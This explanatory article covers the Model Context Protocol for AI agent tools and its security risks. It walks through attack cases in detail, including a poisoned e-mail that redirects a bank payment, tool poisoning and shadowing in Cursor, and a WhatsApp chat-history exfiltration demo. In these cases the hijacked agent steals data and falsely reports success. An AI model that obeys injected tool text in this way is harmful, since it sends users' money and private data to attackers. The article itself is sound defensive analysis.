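# Tool-calling interfaces for AI agents, and the security risks of access to bank accounts and system commands

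## What is a tool-calling interface for AI agents?

A tool-calling interface is a set of rules by which a language model can request an action from an ordinary computer program, such as looking up a record, sending a message or paying a bill. By itself, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or log in to a bank. Without tools, the model lists the steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and types back what happened (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*).

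A *tool* is a function, such as "send payment", that a program runs when a language model requests it. An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again until a task is done. Many makers of tools and agents now use the same interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes it as the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services.

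### How a model comes to act

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant of this kind, and an employee asks it to pay a supplier's invoice of €1,200. The assistant has five tools:

- `read_email` returns messages from the firm's mailbox.
- `read_file` returns the contents of a document on the firm's computers.
- `list_transactions` returns recent entries from the firm's bank account.
- `send_payment` transfers money out of that account.
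- `run_command` runs a system command, as if someone had typed it into a terminal window.

Before the model generates any text, the surrounding program assembles the model's *context*, which is all the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. The context includes the employee's request, standing instructions from the software's developer, and a *tool description* for each of the five tools. Each tool's provider writes its description, which states what the tool does and which arguments it takes. If a firm wrote a tool for its own use, the description is normally the only information the model has about it.

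Developers train current models to write a *tool call* when a tool would help. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The call is only text, so a program has to read it, decide whether to accept it, and run the function before anything happens outside the model. The program then adds the result, called the *tool output*, to the end of the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.

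To pay the invoice, the model might first call `read_email` to find the supplier's message. The output shows that the invoice is in a shared folder, so the model calls `read_file`, which adds the invoice to the context, including the amount, the due date and the supplier's account number. A careful model then calls `list_transactions` to check whether a colleague has already paid. Finding no such payment, it calls `send_payment`, receives the bank's confirmation as output, and writes a sentence to the employee. The loop ends because that sentence contains no tool call. The job took four calls and didn't need `run_command`, though the model could have called it in any round.

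The model chose each step in this sequence based on the last output, whereas in conventional software a programmer fixes the order in advance. If the invoice had been in the body of the e-mail, the model could have skipped `read_file`. This flexibility is why people build agents, but it also means that text arriving halfway through a task can change what the agent does next.

Here is the fourth call as it would travel through MCP, minus some metadata:

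```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "to_account": "(the supplier's account number)",
      "amount": 1200,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "reference": "Invoice 4417"
    }
  }
}
```

The request is written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of the general messaging convention that MCP builds on. The `id` is a number repeated in the response so that the sender can match it to the request. The `method` field gives the kind of request, here a tool call. Inside `params`, `name` selects the tool and `arguments` holds the values the tool needs. The model supplies only the name and the arguments, and the application adds the rest.

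Each tool also has a published definition. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), a definition contains a name, a description and an *input schema*, which lists the arguments, their types and which ones are required. Software can use the schema to reject a payment with no account number, or with a word where the amount should be. But the schema does little to catch a wrong value in the right format. A payment of €12,000 instead of €1,200 would pass unless the provider set a maximum in the schema. These fields also don't record where a value came from. If the model copied an account number from an invoice, the bank's software receives only the number.

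The model also receives errors when calls fail. If a date is in the wrong format, for example, the server sends back a description of the error in words. Under the specification, applications should show this description to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. An agent can therefore retry a rejected call without human involvement.

### From private formats to a common protocol

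OpenAI connected ChatGPT to outside services through plugins in March 2023. In June 2023, it added *function calling* to its API. A developer sends the model descriptions of functions, and the model can answer with JSON that names one of them. Other laboratories released their own formats, which differ in detail and remain in use.

These formats standardized how a model requests a tool, but not how the program that receives the request should connect to the mailbox or the bank. Developers often wrote a separate connector for each pairing of an application with a service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) argues for a shared standard because every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Connecting each of ten applications to each of fifty services would take 500 separate connectors, but with a shared protocol it would take sixty implementations, one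 for each application and one for each service.

David Soria Parra pitched the idea for MCP to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, and the March 2025 version added remote servers and rules for authorisation. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's competitors had adopted the protocol too. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it. That article marked Anthropic's donation of MCP in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that also looks after Kubernetes.

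MCP covers the connection between the application and the tool. It did not replace the vendors' function-calling formats, so the application converts MCP definitions into the format its model expects. AI Engineer, a site for developers, notes that MCP does not need a model, because ordinary code can list a server's tools and call one.

### Applications, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three components. The *application*, which the specification calls the host, is the program the user interacts with. It holds the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and decides which connections to allow. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. An *MCP client* is the part of the application that connects to an MCP server, and the application creates one client for each server. The firm's assistant might have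 four servers, and therefore four clients: one for mail, one for files, one for the bank with its two tools, and one for running commands.

Servers can be *local* or *remote*. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of the code editor Visual Studio Code connecting to one of each. The local server reads files on the user's disk. Visual Studio Code starts it as a process on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages over standard input and output, the channels command-line programs use to pass text to each other. The remote server runs on the platform of Sentry, a company that tracks software errors. It communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically serves many clients at once. The messages have the same format in both cases, so a model can call local and remote tools in the same way.

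A client sends a `tools/list` request to a server, which returns its tool definitions. The application combines the definitions from all its servers into one registry, which it uses to fill the model's context. When the model writes a call, the application looks up which server provides the tool and forwards the call there as a `tools/call` request. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`. The specification advises applications to distinguish such tools by adding a prefix to their names.

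The list of tools can also change after installation, so the tools available a month later may differ from those the employee saw on the first day. When a server sends the list, it states how long the client may rely on it (five minutes in the documentation's example), and it can notify subscribed clients when its tools change.

Under the Model Context Protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, so the bank's server receives the payment call without the e-mail that led to it. This separation applies only between servers, and the model's context can contain the descriptions and outputs from all four together.

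The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. These recommendations use the word "should", which in technical standards marks strong advice, rather than "must", which marks a condition of compliance. The protocol also prescribes no particular way for users and agents to interact, so an application that asks the employee before every payment and one that never asks can both comply with MCP.

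### The version of July 2026

Before the current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, a client had to begin with a handshake. The client sent an `initialize` request, and the two sides agreed on a protocol version and the features each supported. A remote server could also issue a session ID, which the client repeated in every later message. The server stored session data between messages. This works well for one application and one process on the same computer. It is harder for a provider that runs hundreds of copies of a server, because either each client must return to the copy that holds its session data or all the copies must share that data.

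The July version drops both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, so any copy of the server can answer. A metadata field, `_meta`, contains the protocol version, the features the client supports and normally the client's name. The payment call shown earlier omits this field. A client can send `server/discover` first to learn what a server can do, but it doesn't have to. The release also tightened the rules by which clients and servers establish who is authorized to do what. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes statements of support from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division.

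Some tasks still need information to persist between calls. For these, a server can return a *handle*, an identifier such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an argument later. For example, a bank could have one tool that creates a draft payment and returns its number, and another that takes the number and sends the money. The maintainers report that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and carry it between tools. Jones (2026) warns in *MCP Is Growing Up* that a handle that works as a "magic token with unlimited power" only moves the risk to another layer. The specification advises servers that authenticate their callers to check the caller's authorisation each time they receive a handle.

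The redesign also changed how a server asks the user for input. Suppose the bank's server needs confirmation before it sends €1,200. It answers the `send_payment` call with a result marked "input required" and its question. The application shows the question to the employee, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A server may now ask only while it is processing a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended but did not require. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in its post on the release candidate that this rule makes every question traceable to something the user or the agent started. The agent can start a call without telling anyone, though, so the employee may still not expect the question.

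### Access tokens, scopes and injected text

A bank accepts payment orders only from authorized programs. Usually, the employee signs in on the bank's own page and agrees to the connection, and the bank then issues an *access token*, a string that proves to a service that its holder may act for a user. The client attaches the token to its requests without receiving the employee's password. MCP uses *bearer* tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

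The *scope* of a token is the list of actions it permits. With a read-only scope, the assistant could list transactions, but its calls to `send_payment` would fail. A server may also omit tools that the caller's scope does not allow from its tool list, so the model would receive no description of the payment tool.

The common procedure for issuing such tokens is OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in and allow" pages on the web. The *MCP leaderboard* from PostHog, a software analytics company, reports that about 84% of sign-ins to the company's own MCP server used OAuth. The other 16% used a personal API key, a fixed string that the user creates and gives to the program. These figures cover only one company's customers. MCP makes authorisation optional, and according to the NSA many implementations have no authentication.

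*Prompt injection* is text from someone other than the user that the model follows as if it were an instruction. This can happen because the loop puts the employee's request, the tool descriptions and the supplier's e-mail into one context as text. If the e-mail contains an instruction for AI assistants to use a different account number, the model should treat it as part of a document. Whether it does depends on its training and the safeguards around it, because MCP cannot make a model ignore the instruction.

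### How widely agents use MCP

Developers build MCP clients and servers with software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made libraries for each programming language. Soria Parra and Delimarsky put downloads of these kits at more than 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million a month a year earlier. Total downloads since launch had passed 5 billion, with more than 4.5 billion in the latest year. The figures are a better measure of growth than of how many people use the kits. Automated systems download the same package again each time they rebuild a program, so the number of users could be far smaller than 700 million.

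Counts of tool calls would be a better measure, but few companies publish them. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that tool calls by ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026 and more than doubled during August alone. It doesn't give the underlying counts, and a low January level would make the growth look more impressive. Part of the rise comes from the agent's loop, because one request often produces several calls. For example, helping a user prepare for a meeting may involve checking the calendar, recent chat messages, related emails and a few documents.

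There are many MCP servers, but a few account for most of the measured installations. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 listed servers on 5 December 2026 and could measure installations for 24,806 of them. Ten listings accounted for about 65% of the measured installations. Anthropic's own directory is much smaller, with more than 950 servers in July, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A firm that connects its assistant to a popular server therefore shares it with many other users, while tens of thousands of other servers have few known users or none that anyone has counted.

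Models from rival laboratories use the same servers. In one week, Anthropic's models made about 65% of the tool calls to PostHog's server, OpenAI's made 32% and xAI's made 2%. A company that runs a server doesn't need a separate version for each laboratory, which was the purpose of the standard.

MCP is one of several related protocols. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 so that agents from different makers can hand tasks to one another, and several payment protocols let an agent show a merchant what its user has authorised. The distinction between tools and agents is also becoming less clear. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes servers that run long jobs in the background, ask the user questions, and supply *skills*, which are written guidance for a particular kind of work. The application loads a skill into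 the context when a task needs it. A bank's server could therefore give the firm's assistant a whole procedure for paying invoices, along with the tool that pays them.

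## How does a common interface change the attack surface?

The *attack surface* of a system is the set of points where an attacker can influence it. With a hand-written connector, one developer controls most of those points. If the firm's own programmers had connected the assistant to the bank, they would have chosen the two functions, written the descriptions and tested the result, and nothing would change until they released a new version. An attacker would need to find a mistake in their code or get text into the data it fetches.

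A shared interface lets an employee connect the same assistant to a server whose author the firm has never dealt with. With ten applications and twenty services, the standard replaces 200 connectors (10 × 20) with 30 implementations (10 + 20). All 200 connections remain possible, but each now takes a change of settings instead of a programming project. A single bug can also affect more connections. While a bug in a hand-written connector affects one pairing, a bug in one service's MCP server can affect all ten applications, and a bug in one application's client can affect its connections to all twenty services.

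### Counting the paths through one agent

Three of the assistant's five tools bring in text that outsiders can write. `read_email` returns whatever people send to the firm, `read_file` returns documents from suppliers, and `list_transactions` returns payment references, which the payer types in. Two tools act: `send_payment` moves money and `run_command` can change almost anything on the computer. An instruction hidden in the output of any of the three could lead to a call to either of the two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 paths. (This leaves aside the output of `run_command`, which can also contain outsiders' text, for instance when a command downloads a web page.)

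Now the employee adds a tool that reads calendar invitations and another that posts chat messages. There are now 4 × 3 = 12 paths, twice as many as before. Nobody designed a path from a calendar invitation to a bank transfer. It exists because the same model reads invitations and can send payments.

These are counts of possible paths, and an attack along any of them may fail because the model ignores the injected instruction or the bank refuses the payment. A firm with twelve paths therefore isn't necessarily twice as likely to lose money as a firm with six. The same five tools would have six paths even if the firm had written every connector itself. But MCP makes it easier to add another tool, and the person who adds it may not think about the tools already there.

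### When strangers supply the tools

A tool's description influences what the model does, and on a third-party server, a stranger writes that description. An attacker can put instructions in it, a technique called tool poisoning. Users often install these servers with few checks. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% had steps for running code directly from GitHub, a code-sharing site, without checking whether anyone had tampered with it.

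A tool's description can also change after the user has approved the tool, and a dishonest operator has no reason to notify clients. According to *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, MCP gives the client no built-in way to detect such a change or warn the user. An application could store the approved text and compare it with each new version, but only if its developer thinks to add that check.

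The outputs of all the servers enter the same model context, so an account number from an e-mail can end up in a payment, and a bank balance can end up in a chat message. In the payment example, neither server's operator can notice the problem, because the bank's server receives a valid call from an authorised client and the mail server has only returned an e-mail.

A common interface also brings shared code, so a flaw in one of MCP's widely used software kits can affect users of otherwise unrelated products. According to Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) in *Systematization of Knowledge*, attackers can similarly reuse an attack pattern against many implementations once it works against one. With 200 hand-written connectors, they would have more to learn about each target.

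### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations of tools are much more dangerous than others. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes one of them in a widely used rule of thumb. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
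- a way to send data out

His reasoning starts from prompt injection, which works because a model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's. If the model follows an attacker's instructions and can also read private data and contact the outside world, it can send that data to the attacker.

A tool's ability to send data out can be hard to spot. Willison includes any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link to click, because the web address can carry data. The firm's assistant has no tool for sending e-mail, but `run_command` can contact other computers, and `send_payment` has a reference field that the recipient can read.

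Companies that had this problem in their own products usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. That works when one company controls the whole product. But MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, so no single vendor knows which tools a user has combined. The supplier of a mail server, for example, can't know whether the same assistant can also run commands. Willison is sceptical of filters that are claimed to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In a later post, Willison (2025) argues that the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three elements, and that the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest to remove.

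The rule covers only data theft. If an e-mail causes the assistant to pay €1,200 into the wrong account, the firm loses the money even though no private data has leaked. Willison acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and welcomes Meta's broader *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which replaces "a way to send data out" with the ability to change something or communicate externally. Under Meta's rule, an agent with all three properties in one session should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

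Meta's rule treats any two of the properties as acceptable, but Willison soon noted, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm without access to private data. An assistant that reads only public web pages and can delete files would be an example. Meta calls its rule a supplement to other security measures, so satisfying it doesn't make an agent safe. The choice of rule makes little difference for the firm's assistant, which has all three properties under either one.

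### Measuring what the protocol adds

Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much of the danger comes from MCP itself. They began with the specification as it stood in December 2024 and found three weaknesses:

- **Unverified capabilities.** A server declares what it can do, and the client has no authority against which to check the declaration. A server that had declared only that it supplied data could later ask for more.
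- **Sampling without a visible origin.** *Sampling* is a feature that lets a server ask the application's model to generate text. The server could label its message as coming from the user, and none of the three applications the researchers examined showed users the difference.
- **No boundaries between servers.** The specification didn't define how to isolate servers connected to the same application, so output from one could lead to calls on another.

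They then ran 847 attack scenarios on five servers. Four handled files, code repositories, databases and chat messages, and the researchers built the fifth to test unusual cases in the protocol. They adapted 710 scenarios from two existing test suites, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote the other 137 for MCP. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For the baseline, the same models used equivalent tools through direct function calls, without MCP. The researchers kept the injected text and the prompts the same and matched the network delays.

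The results give the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted:

| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP | Difference in percentage points | Relative increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions in data that a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool output | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
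| Sampling | no equivalent | 67.2% | – | – |

The paper's summary gives the increase as "23–41%", but these figures are percentage points, and the range omits the smallest increase. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan's PhD thesis (2026), gives the full range as 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points. Across the three attacks that have a baseline, the average success rate roughly doubles, from 26.4% to 53.7%. The paper's overall figure for MCP, 52.8%, isn't directly comparable because it appears to include the sampling attacks.

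The comparison uses fair controls, but the cause of the gap is unclear. Applications convert MCP definitions into the model's usual format, so the same tools and injected text should give the model much the same context through MCP as through direct function calls. The paper attributes the largest gap to the lack of isolation between servers. But direct function calls normally share one context too, and the paper doesn't describe a barrier between them in the baseline. Elsewhere, it reports an increase of only 7 to 15 points on the established test suites. The models also date from 2024, so the success rates themselves are a poor guide to current agents.

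Attacks succeeded more often with more servers, which is consistent with the count of paths. They succeeded 47.8% of the time with a single server, controlled by the attacker, and 78.3% of the time with five servers, one of them controlled by the attacker. The success rate rose much more slowly than the number of possible paths.

Maloyan and Namiot also propose a fix, AttestMCP, which adds signed certificates for each server's capabilities, proof of who sent each message, and a request for the user's consent before data passes between servers. In their tests it cut the overall success rate of attacks from 52.8% to 12.4%, but that result assumes users read every request carefully. It is also hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which attacks between servers still succeeded 31.7% of the time when users were asked for consent. Only a complete ban on transfers between servers lowered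 that rate to 8.7%, the figure they report for AttestMCP. The ban also reduced the share of tasks agents completed from 94.2% to 61.8%, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from carrying information between tools.

*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite overall ranking. Across 3,250 scenarios on seven models, attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.59% with MCP. The difference came from attacks on the surrounding software, such as malformed requests and tampering with messages in transit. These succeeded 87.98% of the time with function calling but 57% with MCP, which runs tools in a separate server. Attacks aimed at the model succeeded more often with MCP, at 68.28% compared with 59% for function calling.

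An overall score therefore depends on which attacks the testers choose. Both studies found higher success rates under MCP for attacks that work by misleading the model, but the gap was about 9 percentage points in one and 17 to 42 in the other. Neither gives a number that a firm could use to estimate its own risk.

### Is the protocol at fault, or the programs that use it?

Maloyan and Namiot argue that the weaknesses are in the design, so repairing individual servers won't remove them. Sampling is their clearest example, because the specification allowed a server to write in the user's name. The maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 version. The main reason given in the Model Context Protocol's proposal was that few clients had ever supported it, partly because a correct implementation needs a person's approval and other safeguards. The proposal also calls sampling the most security-sensitive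 of the three features it deprecates, because sampling can be used for prompt injection and data theft.

Most applications didn't have the feature, so the 67.2% success rate mattered less in practice than the number suggests. But the feature had been in the standard since its release, available to any developer who wanted it. Although it is now deprecated, it must keep working for at least a year, and Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the earliest possible removal as after July 2027. In the new version, a server can no longer send a sampling request on its own, but it can still include one in its answer to a client's request, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation for Python developers.

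In 2026, OX Security, a company that sells security software, traced a group of flaws in other developers' products to the way the official MCP libraries start local servers. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply: "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Anthropic argued that the attack depends on a change to a file, which the user has to approve. It later advised developers to use this kind of connection with caution and said that they were responsible for securing their code. OX Security replied that one change to the official libraries would protect every project built on them. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but its point is sound whether or not the original behaviour counts as a flaw, because without that change hundreds of developers each have to remember to add the protection themselves.

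Evidence from client software partly supports both sides. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned tools on seven MCP clients, six of them running the same model, and the outcomes differed from client to client. The protocol therefore leaves room for a careful developer to do better. Yet five of the seven clients didn't check tool descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model, and the specification doesn't require them to. It seems fair to blame a developer who skips an obvious check, but when most developers skip it, changing the standard is the more practical fix.

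### The case for a standard

The dangers are older than MCP. Willison's article on the lethal trifecta lists 14 products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had already demonstrated this kind of data theft. Eleven of those cases predate MCP's release in November 2024 and involved connections between models and data that the products' makers had built themselves. Without a common protocol, firms would probably still give agents access to mail and bank accounts, but through connectors that fewer people had examined.

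A standard also lets many developers adopt the same repair. When an application signs in to many services, an attacker may trick it into confusing one sign-in service with another. The July 2026 version of the standard requires every client to check which service sent the response. Model Context Protocol notes that this attack is more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers. The rule therefore partly repairs a problem that the standard made more common. Still, a rule in the specification and a change to the main libraries can reach far more products than 200 separate repairs.

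The same version makes calls easier to filter and log. Each request to a remote server now includes the name of the operation and tool in its headers, the labels that travel with a web message. A firm can place a *gateway*, a program through which all the traffic passes, between its agents and their servers and block `send_payment` by reading only the headers. Servers must reject a request if its headers and contents disagree, so an attacker can't disguise a payment as a search. A shared format for tracing lets the firm follow a call from the application through the server to the systems the server contacts. However, *ChainWatch* points out that the specification doesn't require anyone to keep a record of tool calls.

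Developers use the standard's authentication features unevenly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that about 30% used OAuth and 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys. Many of the others let anyone call their tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers reachable from the internet and found that 380 had no OAuth. The two samples differ. A server that offers only public information may not need a sign-in, but one with access to a mailbox or a bank account does.

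Even together, these controls mostly establish who is calling and which tool is being called. If an e-mail leads the assistant to pay the wrong account, the call still comes from an authorised client, requests a permitted tool and carries a valid token. The gateway logs it in the same form as the payment the employee asked for.

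## How can text from a tool take control of an agent?

An e-mail can redirect a payment because the model receives the e-mail as text in the same context as the employee's request. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for a trick that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which a text submitted for translation contained an instruction to write something else, and the model followed it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that attackers could leave such text in a web page or an e-mail for someone else's assistant to read, instead of typing it into the model themselves.

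### Instructions and data in one context

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL. A careless program builds its query by pasting in whatever a user typed, so a "supplier name" that contains SQL commands can change or delete records. This attack is called SQL injection, and the remedy is a *parameterised query*:

```sql
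SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?
```

The program sends the supplier's name separately from this line. The database takes its command from the line alone, then puts the name in place of the question mark as a value to look up. It never runs any part of the name as a command, whatever characters the name contains.

In 2022, Willison hoped for language models with the same arrangement, with one input for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but it was still open to injection through the data. By April 2023, he thought a true separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so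 far, and does not process instructions and data separately. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that SQL injection can be with parameterised queries.

Applications use special markers to show where the application developer's instructions, the user's message and each tool output begin and end, and model developers train models to give tool output less authority than the user's message. But the markers are part of the same stream of text, and training makes a model more likely to respect them but can't guarantee it.

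Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the markers affect the internal activity of four models. They placed identical passages inside different markers and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to tell which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then marked real user messages as tool output. The probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that this text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the markers alone had determined the result, the probe would have classified nearly all of the text as tool output.

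The probe's score also predicted how often agents obeyed a hidden command. The researchers placed the same command, to send out a private file, in web pages and varied the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, agents obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the probe scored the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored the command most like user text. The wording could itself have affected the results, but the pattern also held among similar wordings. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may distinguish the roles better.

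Most of the models in the paper's other tests ignored nearly all ordinary injections. Ye and colleagues think the models do this mainly by recognising familiar attacks, which would leave them exposed to unfamiliar ones. Some researchers are trying to build the separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, encodes the same word differently in instructions and in data.

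### From a supplier's e-mail to a payment

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the €1,200 invoice, but someone has broken into the supplier's mailbox and added a line to the e-mail about it. The attack could then run as follows:

1. The model calls `read_email`, and the application adds the message to the context. The employee wanted the assistant to read this e-mail, so nothing looks wrong.
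2. The model chooses its next step from a context that now includes the attacker's line. It may still call `read_file` and get the invoice with the correct account number, or the line may lead it to skip the invoice.
3. The model writes the `send_payment` call. If the context contains two account numbers, the model has to pick one. If it follows the e-mail, `to_account` holds the attacker's number, while the amount, currency and reference are all correct.
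4. The bank finds a valid token and a well-formed request, and sends the money.
5. The model tells the employee that it has paid the supplier. Nothing in its context contradicts this.

The added line could be an instruction to the assistant or a false statement about the supplier's bank details. The false statement might work even on a model that never obeys instructions in e-mails, because the assistant's job is to use facts from e-mails. Criminals already use the same trick on human bookkeepers. Many firms therefore have staff phone the supplier before accepting new bank details, but the assistant will skip that step unless someone builds it in.

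The attacker may not need to know which tools the assistant has. Greshake and colleagues observed that it might be enough to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. The attacker also doesn't need access to the supplier's mailbox, since the text could arrive in an e-mail from any address or in the reference on a very small payment to the firm.

### Attacks through tool descriptions

The supplier's e-mail reaches the model as tool output, but an attacker can also use tool descriptions. The routes differ in who writes the text and in how much of it the user gets to see:

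| Route | Who writes the text | When the model reads it | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool output | Anyone who can send an e-mail, publish a web page or make a payment | During the task, after the tool returns | The agent's answer, and sometimes the raw output |
| Tool poisoning | The tool's provider, or someone who controls the server | From the start of the task | The tool's name or a short summary |
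| Description changed after approval | The same people, at a later date | After the application next fetches the tool list | Often nothing, because the old approval still stands |
| Description that affects another server's tool | The provider of any connected server | From the start of the task, even if the agent never calls the provider's own tool | A call to the trusted tool |

The name "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, wrote a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent followed instructions in the tool's description to read files containing login credentials and pass their contents in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window showed a shortened version that left out the stolen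 key.

A tool description is a convenient place for an attacker's instructions because legitimate descriptions contain instructions too. A bank might write that amounts must be in euros, or that the agent should check recent transactions before it pays. A model that ignored all these instructions would use its tools badly, so developers can't just train models to disregard them.

Users have little chance to catch the problem. Huang and colleagues found that some MCP clients show a tool's full description during set-up, but users typically don't see it when the tool runs. They also cite a survey that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. That figure doesn't measure how many of those servers have been used in attacks.

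A tool's description can change after installation, so even a user who read every description then may not have seen the current version. Microsoft (2026) describes how such a change could affect a finance team whose agent handles suppliers' invoices. The agent is connected to the firm's list of approved suppliers, the firm's e-mail, and an outside service that checks bank details. The team approves the outside service without a separate security review. Later, a developer at the service changes the tool's description but leaves its name and public summary unchanged. The new description contains an instruction to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them whenever the agent requests a check.

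An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent sends the invoice data with its request to the outside service, which returns a plausible answer, and the analyst notices nothing. Each step is permitted, because the analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the firm has approved the service. Microsoft reports that attackers used techniques like this against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it names no victims and gives no count.

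Honest providers often change their tools, which makes a malicious change harder to notice. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* covers six weeks of changes to connectors, the ready-made links between these assistants and services such as Gmail and Slack. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 changed, and their vendors added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming. At the average rate, a firm with four connectors would get about two rewritten descriptions in six weeks. Someone could read that many if the application reported them.

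A tool description from one server can also change how an agent uses another server's tool. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*. In a second test with Cursor, its researchers connected a trusted server for sending e-mail and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description contained a false rule about addressing e-mails. The agent then sent every e-mail to the researchers' address, even when the user had named a different recipient. This worked without the agent calling the malicious tool, and the new recipient appeared in the conversation log only in the arguments of the tool calls.

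### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) six days after it named tool poisoning. The attack combined a changed tool description with shadowing. The agent was again connected to two servers. A trusted server let it read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and a second server, which the researchers controlled, offered a tool that returned a fact of the day.

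The fact tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. Its server later replaced that description with instructions for using the WhatsApp server's sending tool. Under these instructions, the model was to send messages to a number the researchers had chosen and include earlier chats. The next time the user asked the agent to send a message, it sent the user's chat history to the researchers through WhatsApp.

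The user's approvals didn't prevent this. The user had approved the fact tool under its old description, and the client didn't announce the change. The client asked for confirmation before sending the WhatsApp message, but the user had asked for a message and the confirmation request named the trusted tool, so there was little reason to refuse. Only the arguments were wrong. The recipient appeared as a bare phone number, which is hard to check for anyone who looks people up by name. The message looked like a short greeting because the chat history was so far to the right that the user would have had to scroll to see it.

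WhatsApp's encryption between phones didn't protect the messages, because the agent read them after decryption, using the user's own access. Putting the malicious server in a *sandbox*, which limits the files and programs a process can reach, wouldn't have helped either. The server's description alone was enough to redirect the agent, without the server touching any of the user's files.

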